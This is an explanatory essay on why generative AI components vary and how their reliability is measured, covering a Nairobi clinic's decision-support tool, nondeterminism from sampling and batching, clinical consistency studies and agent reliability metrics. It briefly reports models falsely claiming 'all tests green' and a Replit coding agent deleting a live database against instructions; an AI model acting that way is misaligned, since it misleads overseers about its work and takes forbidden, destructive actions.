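# Generative AI in human organisations: why it is unpredictable, how to evaluate it and how to limit the risk

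## What does a generative AI component add to a system already run by variable people?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, code, images or actions in response to a request. Most versions that people encounter at work run on large language models, which are statistical models trained on very large collections of text. Organisations seldom use such a model by itself. A hospital attaches one to its patient records, a bank puts one behind its customer chat, and a software firm gives one to its programmers. The model is then a *generative AI component*, meaning a model that produces text, code or actions within a larger process that also involves people and other software.

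That larger process is a *socio-technical system*, in which people, rules, tools and organisations together produce an outcome that none of them produces alone. Such systems have always had *variability*, meaning differences in how someone or something does a task, or in the result, when the task is nominally the same. Software usually stayed constant, but a generative component also varies.

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model comments on the notes that health workers write about their patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of Penda or the AI company OpenAI, describes how it works. The health workers are clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend one under supervision. When an officer finishes typing in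 a main field of the electronic record and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes every decision.

Two officers will write up the same cough differently, and the same officer may write less at the end of a night shift than at the start. The model may also return yellow for a note one time and red another, for technical reasons explained in the next section.

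This alone does not make the clinic unpredictable. A system is *unpredictable* to a given observer if that observer cannot foresee what it will do, and a system can vary a lot while staying within a predictable range. The blog post *LLM assisted coding is not deterministic* (2026) uses the example of a casino, where nobody can predict the result of a single game but the odds are reliable over many games. Conversely, physical laws determine the weather, but forecasters still get it wrong.

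*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a measure of unpredictability. An observer with a limited set of forecasting methods forecasts how well the system will do in each case, and each forecast is penalised by its distance from what happened. The system's unpredictability for that observer is the lowest average penalty that any of those methods can reach. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 0.7 and the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which no amount of extra computing can reduce. The observer learns little from an average success rate. The paper gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5%. One of them does worse as roads get more winding, so its passengers can plan around the weakness, while another fails in a pattern that no simple forecast captures. A system that always fails also gets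 a perfect score on this measure, so predictability is worth having only together with good results.

### Two views of human variability

Safety researchers were arguing about human variability long before language models existed. In the older view, written procedures set out the safe way to do a job, and accidents happen when people depart from them. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, call this view Safety-I. It treats people mainly as a hazard because they are the most variable part of the system. The psychologist Reason (2000), in *Human error*, lists the usual remedies, including poster campaigns, additional procedures, disciplinary measures and retraining. A more drastic remedy is automation. Hollnagel, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety body, says that after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the "obvious" course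 seemed to be to replace people with machines or demand their strict compliance.

The newer view comes from *resilience engineering*, a branch of safety research that took shape in the 2000s. It starts from the observation that procedures are always incomplete. Hollnagel and colleagues distinguish work-as-imagined, the job as the manual describes it, from work-as-done, the job as staff do it on a particular day. In their example, a guideline on headache or asthma runs to fifty pages or more, and an emergency doctor who read and applied all of it for every such patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Staff get their work done by adjusting how they do it, and on this view the same habit of adjusting produces both good and bad outcomes.

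Suppose the guideline in the Nairobi clinic calls for a blood test, but the laboratory's machine is down. An officer departs from procedure by treating the patient based on symptoms and asking them to return the next day. This is a violation under the older view, but under the newer one it is what kept the clinic working.

Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, explains that plans, procedures and automation cannot cover everything that will happen, because every system has finite resources and a changing environment. He uses the term *adaptive capacity* for what fills the gap, "the potential for adjusting patterns of activities to handle future changes". Someone with adaptive capacity may well stick to the plan, provided they keep checking whether it still fits. Reason found support for the idea in studies of nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants,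 which do dangerous work with few accidents. These organisations follow the ordinary hierarchy in quiet periods and hand control to the experts on the spot in an emergency.

In *Safety-III*, the safety engineer Leveson (2026) criticises the contrast between the two views. She denies that Safety-I was ever the prevailing approach in any industry, since engineers have always worked mainly on prevention and counted on operators to adapt. She argues that variation is a safety concern only when it takes the system outside safe boundaries, and that constraining it can then be right. A pilot with twenty seconds left to act, for example, needs a drilled procedure. She also doubts that people learn much from success, because a long run without accidents tends to make them overconfident. Her history may be fairer than Hollnagel's, but their practical positions are close, since both want people to be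 able to adjust.

Leveson points out that people usually vary their work for good reasons, whereas a device such as a brake or a heart monitor should not vary at random. This distinction matters more here because a generative component is a device that varies.

### A machine that varies

Before it used generative AI, Penda added decision trees to its electronic record in 2019 and 2020 to remind officers of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within twelve months, while other quality work was also under way, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the decision trees could not cover the range of problems seen in a primary care clinic, so Penda turned to a language model.

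The wider range comes with less predictability. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways generative systems differ from earlier software. Developers deliberately leave their use open-ended, so it is hard to say in advance what a test should measure. The same input can lead to different outputs. Engineers can seldom trace a particular behaviour to a design choice, such as the choice of training data.

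Penda's staff ran into that last difficulty when they set the threshold for red alerts. In a decision tree the threshold is a rule that someone can read and change, but in AI Consult it depended on the wording of the model's instructions and a handful of worked examples in them. Staff added examples so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert. When they tried the tool on cases in early tests, they learned that it also gave red alerts far too often for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling all of them would have changed clinical practice more than the clinics could manage, so staff made the threshold more lenient.

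Software engineers tend to regard variability as a defect. The blog post *On variability* (Hochstein, February 2026) gives the example of a "flaky" test, which passes on one run and fails on the next even though nothing has changed. It also cites a remark by the technology chief of a firm that supplies banks, that a customer who transfers $10 must not find that $9.99 has moved.

Hochstein, who works in software, applies the two views of human variability to language models in his post. On the old view, a model that varies is one more unreliable worker. He thinks the newer view is useful here, because developers deliberately add randomness to a model's choice of words, and readers judged the output better for it. He concludes that variability is probably essential to any system that does complex cognitive work, and he predicts that it will never go away. But he would not say that models have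 adaptive capacity, and he expects people to remain on call for software failures for the rest of his career.

That reservation is a judgement about the models of early 2026, not a measurement, and models have improved since. But there is reason to take it seriously however capable models become. An officer who skips a test because the laboratory is shut is responding to conditions at the clinic that day, whereas a model that returns yellow on Monday and red on Tuesday for an identical note is varying for reasons unrelated to the patient or the clinic. Models also respond to differences in their input, which is much closer to adjustment, but they can only do so for circumstances that somebody has typed in or that reach them through a connected source.

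### How the component differs from a colleague

People who work with these tools naturally compare them to a new colleague, and the comparison has some merit. The software author Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, accepts it up to a point, but objects that models would report "all tests green" when he could run the tests and see them fail. A junior engineer who did that repeatedly would soon be referred to human resources.

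His joke is about accountability. An organisation can question, retrain or dismiss an employee, and the state can prosecute one. Hochstein's post opens with ReDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville who unintentionally gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017. The patient died, the hospital fired Vaught, and Tennessee convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Hochstein considers the case a modern witch-burning, and Reason's work suggests that such prosecutions may do harm because staff who fear blame stop reporting mistakes, and the organisation no longer learns about its hazards. Still, a nurse can explain what she saw and did, and can take more care next time because she has something at stake. AI Consult has no such stake and can do neither. If an officer follows a bad red alert, responsibility falls on the officer, Penda or the supplier, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points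 out that liability generally depends on whether anybody could have foreseen the harm.

Colleagues also make familiar mistakes. Reason observed that similar circumstances provoke similar errors in quite different people, and institutions have had a long time to build defences against these errors. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) mention hospital staff who mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments after it. They argue that such defences fit models badly, because model errors come without warning, do not cluster around hard topics, and are stated as confidently as correct answers.

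The claim about clustering has not held up. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. The study also grouped the tasks into sets of four close variants and measured how often a model would get all four right on four attempts each, sixteen answers in all. Those five models averaged 85.8%. If their errors were spread evenly and independently, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular tasks. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

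Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI makes strange mistakes is better supported. A person who can do advanced mathematics can be trusted to count mugs, but the same cannot be assumed of a model. The test does not measure how common these mistakes are in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed and at least three out of four people had solved.

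The model also lacks the officer's local knowledge, such as that the pharmacy has run out of a drug or that this patient walked two hours to get here. A new recruit would lack it too, but would pick it up within weeks of working there. Penda had to write its circumstances into the model's instructions, along with a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines, and the model had no access to anything that nobody thought to write down.

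### "People are unpredictable too"

Defenders of generative AI often reply that human work was never predictable either. *LLM assisted coding is not deterministic* argues that a customer who commissions a program cannot foresee what code a human developer will write, how long the work will take or where the code will break. The industry manages this uncertainty with tests, trial environments and ways to undo a bad release. DO-178C, aviation's guidance for aircraft software, similarly sets objectives and requires proof that the software meets them, but lets the company choose how to write it. Fowler notes that structural engineers have always built in tolerances for what they cannot measure, and he regards software engineering, with its deterministic machines, as the exception.

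This answers the complaint that models vary. People vary too, and organisations still employ them, so variation alone is not a reason to reject a component. But code is a favourable example. A model may write a sorting program differently each time, but once a version has passed its tests, that version can run unchanged for years. In the clinic, the model stays in the process, so each comment is new, and an officer acts on it within minutes.

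The reply also holds only if people and models vary in similar ways, and the evidence on this is mixed. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few examples. For about half of the wrong answers, from people and models alike, they found a short program that reproduced the answer exactly. Both groups tended to settle on rules that were too simple or that explained only some of the examples. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports similar inconsistencies in people and models on everyday questions, such as whether soup left on a table gets warmer or colder.

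Other work finds that people and models with similar scores can make different kinds of errors. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) had people and models recall strings of digits. In one condition that brought the models' scores closer to the human ones, 87% of the models' wrong answers still had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. A checker who looked for missing digits would therefore catch many of the human errors but few of the models'. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the general point in May 2025. He said that models probably make things up less often than people do, "but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", as reported in Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025). He has an interest in the first claim, but the second is a concession and matters more to whoever has to check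 the work.

Even similar errors would not cancel out unless the model was right where the worker was wrong and the worker acted on its advice. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes model errors as depending on the reader, since fluent text and the effort of checking it both make a mistake easier to miss. When Penda reviewed an early version of its tool, it also found many cases in which officers had not followed correct, usable advice. If a comment arrived after an officer had explained the next steps to the patient, the officer found it awkward to go back on them.

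An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that officers working alone make a mistake in 10% of notes. The model flags 80% of those mistakes and officers act on three in four of those flags, so 4% of notes keep their mistake. The model also raises a false concern about 5% of the sound notes, and officers wrongly follow two in five of these, which adds 1.8%. The total falls from 10% to 5.8%. In another clinic, hurried officers often leave out the finding that would reveal the mistake, so the same model flags only 40% of mistakes, and officers accept every comment it makes. Uncaught mistakes then affect 6% of notes and false concerns add 4.5%, for a total of 10.5%, slightly worse than without the model.

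## Why does the same model give different answers?

AI Consult, the clinic tool in Nairobi, may mark a patient's note yellow one time and red the next, even if nobody has changed the note. This can happen because software picks the model's words partly at random, because the computers that run the model round numbers differently when they are busy, or because the supplier has changed something since the last request. Two notes that look equivalent to a clinical officer may also get different comments because their wording differs.

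### Random choice of words

A language model writes its response one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token by lot, which is called *sampling*. The usual conversion is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over all the candidates. T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores.

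Suppose the only two candidates are "yellow", with a score of 2, and "red", with a score of 1. At T = 1 the probability of "yellow" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability to 88%, and raising it to 2 lowers the probability to 62%. As T approaches zero, the probability approaches 100%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

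The longer a response is, the more likely two runs are to differ. If a comment contains ten independent choices like this one, two runs will agree on all ten less than 1% of the time at T = 1, and about 9% of the time at T = 0.5. Most of these differences affect only the phrasing, but if the token that names the colour differs, the officer sees a different colour.

A computer normally makes random draws with a formula that starts from a number called a *seed*, so reusing the seed should reproduce the draws. But in *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, a guide for developers, OpenAI promised only a "best effort". Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that responses can vary even when the seed and all other settings match, and that longer responses vary more.

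Some suppliers have also withdrawn the temperature setting. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, tells its customers that the setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can return an error. An organisation may therefore be unable to turn the randomness off.

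### Rounding and server load

At temperature zero the highest score always wins, so the output should never vary. It still does, because of the way computers add.

Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. A machine that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1230, gets 1234 and rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238 rounds to 1240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example from an ordinary computer: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

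This does not explain why a model's output varies, since a machine that always adds in the same order always gets the same result. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, by Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, gives a common explanation: graphics processors do many additions at once and combine the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. Its test program multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got an identical result each time. The lab also points out that the calculations that turn a prompt into scores normally avoid any operation whose order depends on timing.

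The variation comes from other customers' requests. A server saves time by processing several requests together in a *batch*, and its software divides up the additions differently for a large batch than for a small one. The server can therefore round the calculations for the same note differently at busy and quiet times. It would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a customer can't see or control what the others send.

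The rounding differences are tiny and affect the output only when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores. Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

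Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single difference tends to spread. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests through a small model one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two responses typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further matching stretches of text.

A model can word its solution differently and still reach the same answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording of the solution changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Each model's accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed these changes. They would matter in a clinic, because each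 one would mean that a patient's answer depended on how busy the server was.

The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which engineers call *batch invariance*. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. But the fix slows the model down: in a separate test with a smaller model, work that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

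Adoption since then has been limited. SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs that many organisations use to run models, both offer a deterministic mode that the operator has to switch on. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch invariance* lists testing and model training among the uses. Gond and colleagues (January 2026) found that deterministic operation was still largely confined to debugging and verification, and suggested that the slowdown may be the reason. In their test, an SGLang server handled eleven requests at 931 tokens a second, but slowed to about 415 when one of them required a deterministic response.

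Removing this variation now slows models down less than it did. *DeepSeek V4 Infra*, an engineer's summary from April 2026, describes batch-invariant routines that the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote for its own model, so at least one major developer has built the fix in. It gives debugging and consistent training as the motives. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to a fixed shape. In November, Xin and colleagues measured the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM on larger models and found that they took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own method, which fixes the choice of calculation routine in advance for the expected traffic, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026), which also fixes the shape of the batch, reports an overhead of 5% to 7% on two small models. With overheads this small, speed is no longer a strong reason to leave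 the variation in.

The guarantee is narrower than the word "deterministic" suggests. With the method of Xin and colleagues, outputs match only on the same installation with the same configuration. Their system and SGLang's deterministic mode were each perfectly repeatable, but they scored slightly differently on the same mathematics problems. If a hospital moved its model to new servers, some comments could change, even though the new ones would be just as repeatable as the old.

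Karelin and colleagues speculate that this noise may contribute to what models can do, as noise does in some living systems. The mathematics results don't support this idea for rounding noise, since both models were about as accurate without it.

### Wording and earlier conversation

The scores in the formula depend on everything in the model's input, including the standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and the words the model has already written in its answer. Changing any of these changes the scores, even if the meaning stays the same.

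*Prompt sensitivity* is a change in a model's output caused by rewording a request without changing its meaning. One officer may write "fever for three days" and another "febrile since Monday, today Thursday". Both describe the same patient, but they consist of different tokens, which the model learned from different contexts in its training text. The difference in wording usually shifts the scores too little to change the answer, but it can change the answer if "yellow" and "red" are nearly tied.

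Penda's staff used this mechanism when they added worked examples to the model's instructions to move the threshold for red alerts. People can also change the model's answers this way by accident, for instance when an administrator tidies up a template. The next section covers measuring how often harmless rewording changes an answer.

Earlier conversation has a similar effect. Suppose a doctor asks a chat model about a cough, and by chance the first response mentions pneumonia rather than bronchitis. The word stays in the input, and every later response builds on it. If the doctor types the same question at the end of a long conversation and in a new window, the model therefore receives two different inputs.

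The history of a conversation can affect the rounding. Servers store intermediate results from earlier turns to avoid repeating work, and Xin and colleagues explain that this changes how the software groups its additions. If a model reads 100 tokens and then writes 50, the software groups the additions differently than if the same 150 tokens had arrived all at once. Somebody who pastes an old conversation into a new window to check a response may therefore get a different one.

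Users may also not know how much of the conversation the model still has. Anthropic's newest models write out reasoning before they respond, and this reasoning normally stays in the record of the conversation. When a customer switches a conversation from Claude Fable 5.2 to another model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, the company's servers remove Fable's reasoning. The request succeeds without an error message, and the second model works from a shorter record.

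### Changes by the supplier

Most organisations rent their model from a supplier and use it over the internet. The supplier can change the model, the software around it or the tools it uses, sometimes without the customer doing anything.

The same model can give different answers when its tools change. On October 7, 2026, Anthropic changed the tool that fetches web pages in its service for *agents*, which are models that take a series of actions with tools instead of only answering. From that day, the tool would fetch an address only if the address had already appeared in certain places, such as a user's message or a search result. An address that appeared only in the agent's standing instructions or in an attached document no longer counted. If a hospital's agent looked up a treatment guideline at an address in those instructions, it would now get an error and, unless the hospital noticed,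 write its advice without the guideline. Anthropic made the change so that attackers would find it harder to extract private data through web addresses.

That November, the same company also listed in its notes three models already in use, including Claude Opus 4.7, as now carrying a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks their text as AI-generated. It does not say there whether the watermark affects the content of responses. Customers who set their own temperature on one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may get text without the watermark, which suggests that the watermark works through the choice of words.

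Suppliers also withdraw models. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, giving customers two months to switch. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns that applications may need occasional updates to keep working. Code written for Claude Sonnet 5 can break in five ways on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of these produce an error that a programmer can find and fix, but a change in the model's judgement does not. Penda had adjusted its red alerts by trial on particular cases, and a new model given the same instructions might set the threshold for a red alert differently. Anthropic publishes a separate prompting guide for each new model, which implies that instructions sometimes need to change with the model.

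Customers can often ask for a fixed version of a model. Otherwise, the same name may refer to different models at different times. For example, OpenAI has a model called "chat-latest", and its *Changelog* says the underlying version "will be regularly updated". Even when the version is fixed, the servers that run it can change. In its guide to seeds, OpenAI said that it might change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year, and it supplied a code with each response so that customers could tell when this had happened.

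### The same patient, five times

These causes matter most when a decision is finely balanced. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on such decisions in March and April 2025. Five were general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, and the sixth was OpenEvidence, a medical product. The researchers wrote four short cases about hospital patients, each ending in a yes-or-no question on which guidelines give limited direction and doctors are known to disagree.

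The researchers put each case to each model five times, for a total of 120 responses. They used identical wording, began a new conversation each time and made sure no memory of earlier conversations was active. This ruled out prompt sensitivity and conversation history as causes. They left the temperature at each product's default, as a busy doctor would, so sampling probably explains much of the variation within each model.

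| Decision | Majority recommendation of the six models | Models that gave the same recommendation all five times |
|---|---|---|
| Transfuse a heart failure patient whose haemoglobin is just below the usual threshold | 4 transfuse, 2 observe | 2 |
| Restart a blood thinner before discharge after treatment of a bleeding ulcer | 3 restart, 3 wait | 2 |
| Discharge a recovering pneumonia patient whose kidney test has worsened slightly | 3 discharge, 3 delay | 4 |
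| Give a temporary substitute while a blood thinner is paused for a procedure | 1 give it, 5 do not | 4 |

In 12 of the 24 combinations of model and case, the model gave the same recommendation all five times. In six it gave a different recommendation once, and in the other six its recommendations split three to two. OpenEvidence was the only product that never changed its recommendation.

Landon and colleagues scored consistency as the share of the five runs that agreed with the majority. This score cannot fall below 0.6, because at least three of five yes-or-no answers must agree. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 0.69. The models averaged 0.85, roughly halfway between coin-tossing and perfect consistency.

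A doctor who asked only once would have had little warning that the answer might change. None of the models' answers mentioned that the case itself was uncertain, and those recommending transfusion tended to be firm. Even consistent answers could rest on faulty reasoning. Google's Gemini advised against discharging the pneumonia patient all five times, but misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury each time.

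The study did not put the cases to doctors. The researchers cite earlier surveys in which clinicians differed on some of the same decisions, and in a summary for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they say that six clinicians would also likely disagree. That is a reasonable expectation, but disagreement between doctors does not show how often one doctor would reverse a decision on seeing the same case again. This is hard to test because doctors may remember the case. Without such a test, the study cannot show that the models were less consistent than doctors.

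Other studies have found models more consistent. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* reports that GPT-4 and PaLM 2, two models from 2023, gave the same treatment recommendation in ten repeated runs on the same patient data, while smaller models contradicted themselves. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) put 60 brief medical dilemmas to five models three times each, at temperature zero. GPT-5 gave the same answer all three times in 95% of cases, and the other models ranged from 85% to 100%. The lower temperature may explain part of the difference from the hospital study, but the two studies also used different questions and different models.

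The ethics study also shows that repeatability reveals little about an answer. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, did not change its answer in any of the 60 cases. But it approved the proposed action 17% of the time, while the other four models approved it 39% to 44% of the time.

### Deterministic but unpredictable

A system is *deterministic* if the same input always produces the same output. Batch invariance, together with temperature zero or a fixed seed, can make a model deterministic as long as the supplier changes nothing. Determinism does not guarantee that anyone can foresee the output.

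In practice, a model seldom receives exactly the same input twice. The next patient has a slightly different history, or a different officer writes the note. Karelin and colleagues describe how the many layers of a large model can amplify tiny numerical differences into quite different text, and a change of wording is a much larger difference than a rounding error. The only sure way to learn what the model will do with a new note is to run it.

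A deterministic tool can be far harder to predict than one that samples at random. For example, a deterministic version of AI Consult might return red for 30 of a hundred harmless rewordings of one note and yellow for the other 70, with no pattern that anyone can find. It would return the same colour every time for the same wording, but the best available forecast for the next rewording would be a 30% chance of red. The average squared error of that forecast would be 0.21, the same as for the 70% coin in the previous section. Forecasts for a tool that samples at random but returns yellow 99% of the time for every rewording would have an average squared error of about 0.01.

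If an organisation tests the deterministic tool on the same note a hundred times, the matching answers count as only one observation and are no more reassuring than a single answer. To find out how the tool will respond to the next patient, the tester has to vary the note.

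## How is a model's reliability measured before people use it?

Developers usually test a model on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with an answer key, and publish the percentage it gets right. Benchmarks for agents typically run each task once, under fixed conditions. From the percentage, a buyer can estimate how often the agent fails, but not whether it would fail on the same tasks next time, whether different wording would cause more failures, whether the agent gives any warning, or how much damage each failure does.

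*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures to fill these gaps. The Princeton University researchers studied how industries such as aviation and nuclear power decide whether a system is dependable, and adapted the ideas that recurred. They were responding to failures such as one in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

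### Two agents that both average 80%

Suppose an airline tests two agents on ten customer requests and runs each request five times. Agent A succeeds on four of the five runs of every request. Agent B succeeds every time on eight requests and fails every time on the other two. Both succeed on 40 of 50 runs, an average of 80%.

If the airline can work out what agent B's two failed requests have in common, it can send requests like those to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. It can't do this with agent A, which may fail on any request. Agent A could also give different answers to two customers with the same booking and question, offering one a refund and refusing the other.

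Rabanser and colleagues capture the difference with a measure called *outcome consistency*:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

An agent's score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Agent A succeeds in 80% of its runs on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on each task and overall. Agent B scores 1 on every task, including the two it always fails.

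The formula in the paper's first version gave 0 to any task on which the runs disagreed at all, according to the project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Agent A would have scored 0, the same as an agent that succeeds half the time. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the published version corrects it.

Other measures combine several attempts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) analyse two common ones in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If agent A's true success rate is 80% on every request and its runs are independent, the chance that all five runs succeed is 0.8⁵ (33%), and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵ (99.97%).

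| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| Chance that all five runs of a task succeed (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |
| Chance that at least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |

A company that looked only at pass@5 would choose agent A. Agent A would suit a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, but not the airline, whose customers get the first attempt.

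### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues group their twelve measures into four dimensions. *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. It covers outcomes, the mix and order of the agent's actions, and the resources it uses. Two runs of a coding agent may both add the same check to a login form, but one may edit the form first while the other writes tests first, which complicates review. For resources such as time and cost, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean and turn the result, v, into a score with exp(−v). An agent whose costs have a standard deviation of half the mean scores 0.61. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources.

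*Robustness* is whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change. The researchers run the tasks again with a deliberate change and compare the results:

robustness = accuracy with the change / normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

The study rewords requests to measure prompt sensitivity, makes tools fail, and changes the format of the data. An agent that normally succeeds on 80% of tasks and on 72% of reworded ones scores 0.9 (72 ÷ 80).

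*Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence is a useful guide to its success. One part of this is *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. The researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compute

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The other part is *discrimination*, which is whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. To measure it, the researchers take every possible pair of one success and one failure, and count the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Princeton's *Methodology* page specifies that ties count as half, so an agent that always states the same confidence scores 0.5.

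Suppose agent B gets eight of ten requests right and states 80% confidence after each one. Its calibration is perfect because its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but its discrimination is 0.5 because its confidence does not help anyone find the two failures. Now suppose it states 95% on the eight requests it gets right and 20% on the other two. Discrimination rises to 1, but calibration falls to 0.92 because the agent is always right where it states 95% and always wrong where it states 20%. The airline would still much prefer the second set of statements, because they show which requests failed.

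A third measure, the *Brier score*, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* applies the same squared penalty to an outside observer's forecasts. Agent B's Brier score rises from 0.84 with the first set of statements to 0.99 with the second. Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability with the Brier score alone.

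*Safety* here has a narrow meaning, the harm an agent does by breaking rules while it works on a legitimate task. An airline's agent might skip an identity check or refund the wrong amount. The researchers compute

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A minor violation has a weight of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a severe one 1, and only the worst violation in each task counts.

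The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out because rare disasters barely affect an average. If safety were averaged in, an agent that caused a catastrophe 1% of the time would lose almost nothing in the overall score. They instead treat safety as a constraint, so good scores elsewhere cannot make up for a decline in it.

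This is a sound choice, but the safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The score is 0.99 whether a model commits severe violations in 1% of tasks or minor violations in 4%. A buyer also needs the number of violations at each level of severity, which the study reports for one of its benchmarks.

### An experiment with 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. The first, τ-bench, imitates an airline's customer service. A *simulated user*, a model that plays a human user in a test, asks for something such as an earlier flight. The agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the study used the other 26.

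The second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that take several steps to answer, such as searching the web and then reading a spreadsheet. People typically get more than 90% of them right.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes random sampling but leaves other causes of variation, such as rounding and server load. Models that write out their reasoning before answering had no adjustable temperature, so they ran on their suppliers' settings.

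In one test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typing errors. In another, software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of the agent's calls to its tools. A further test renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the task for violations.

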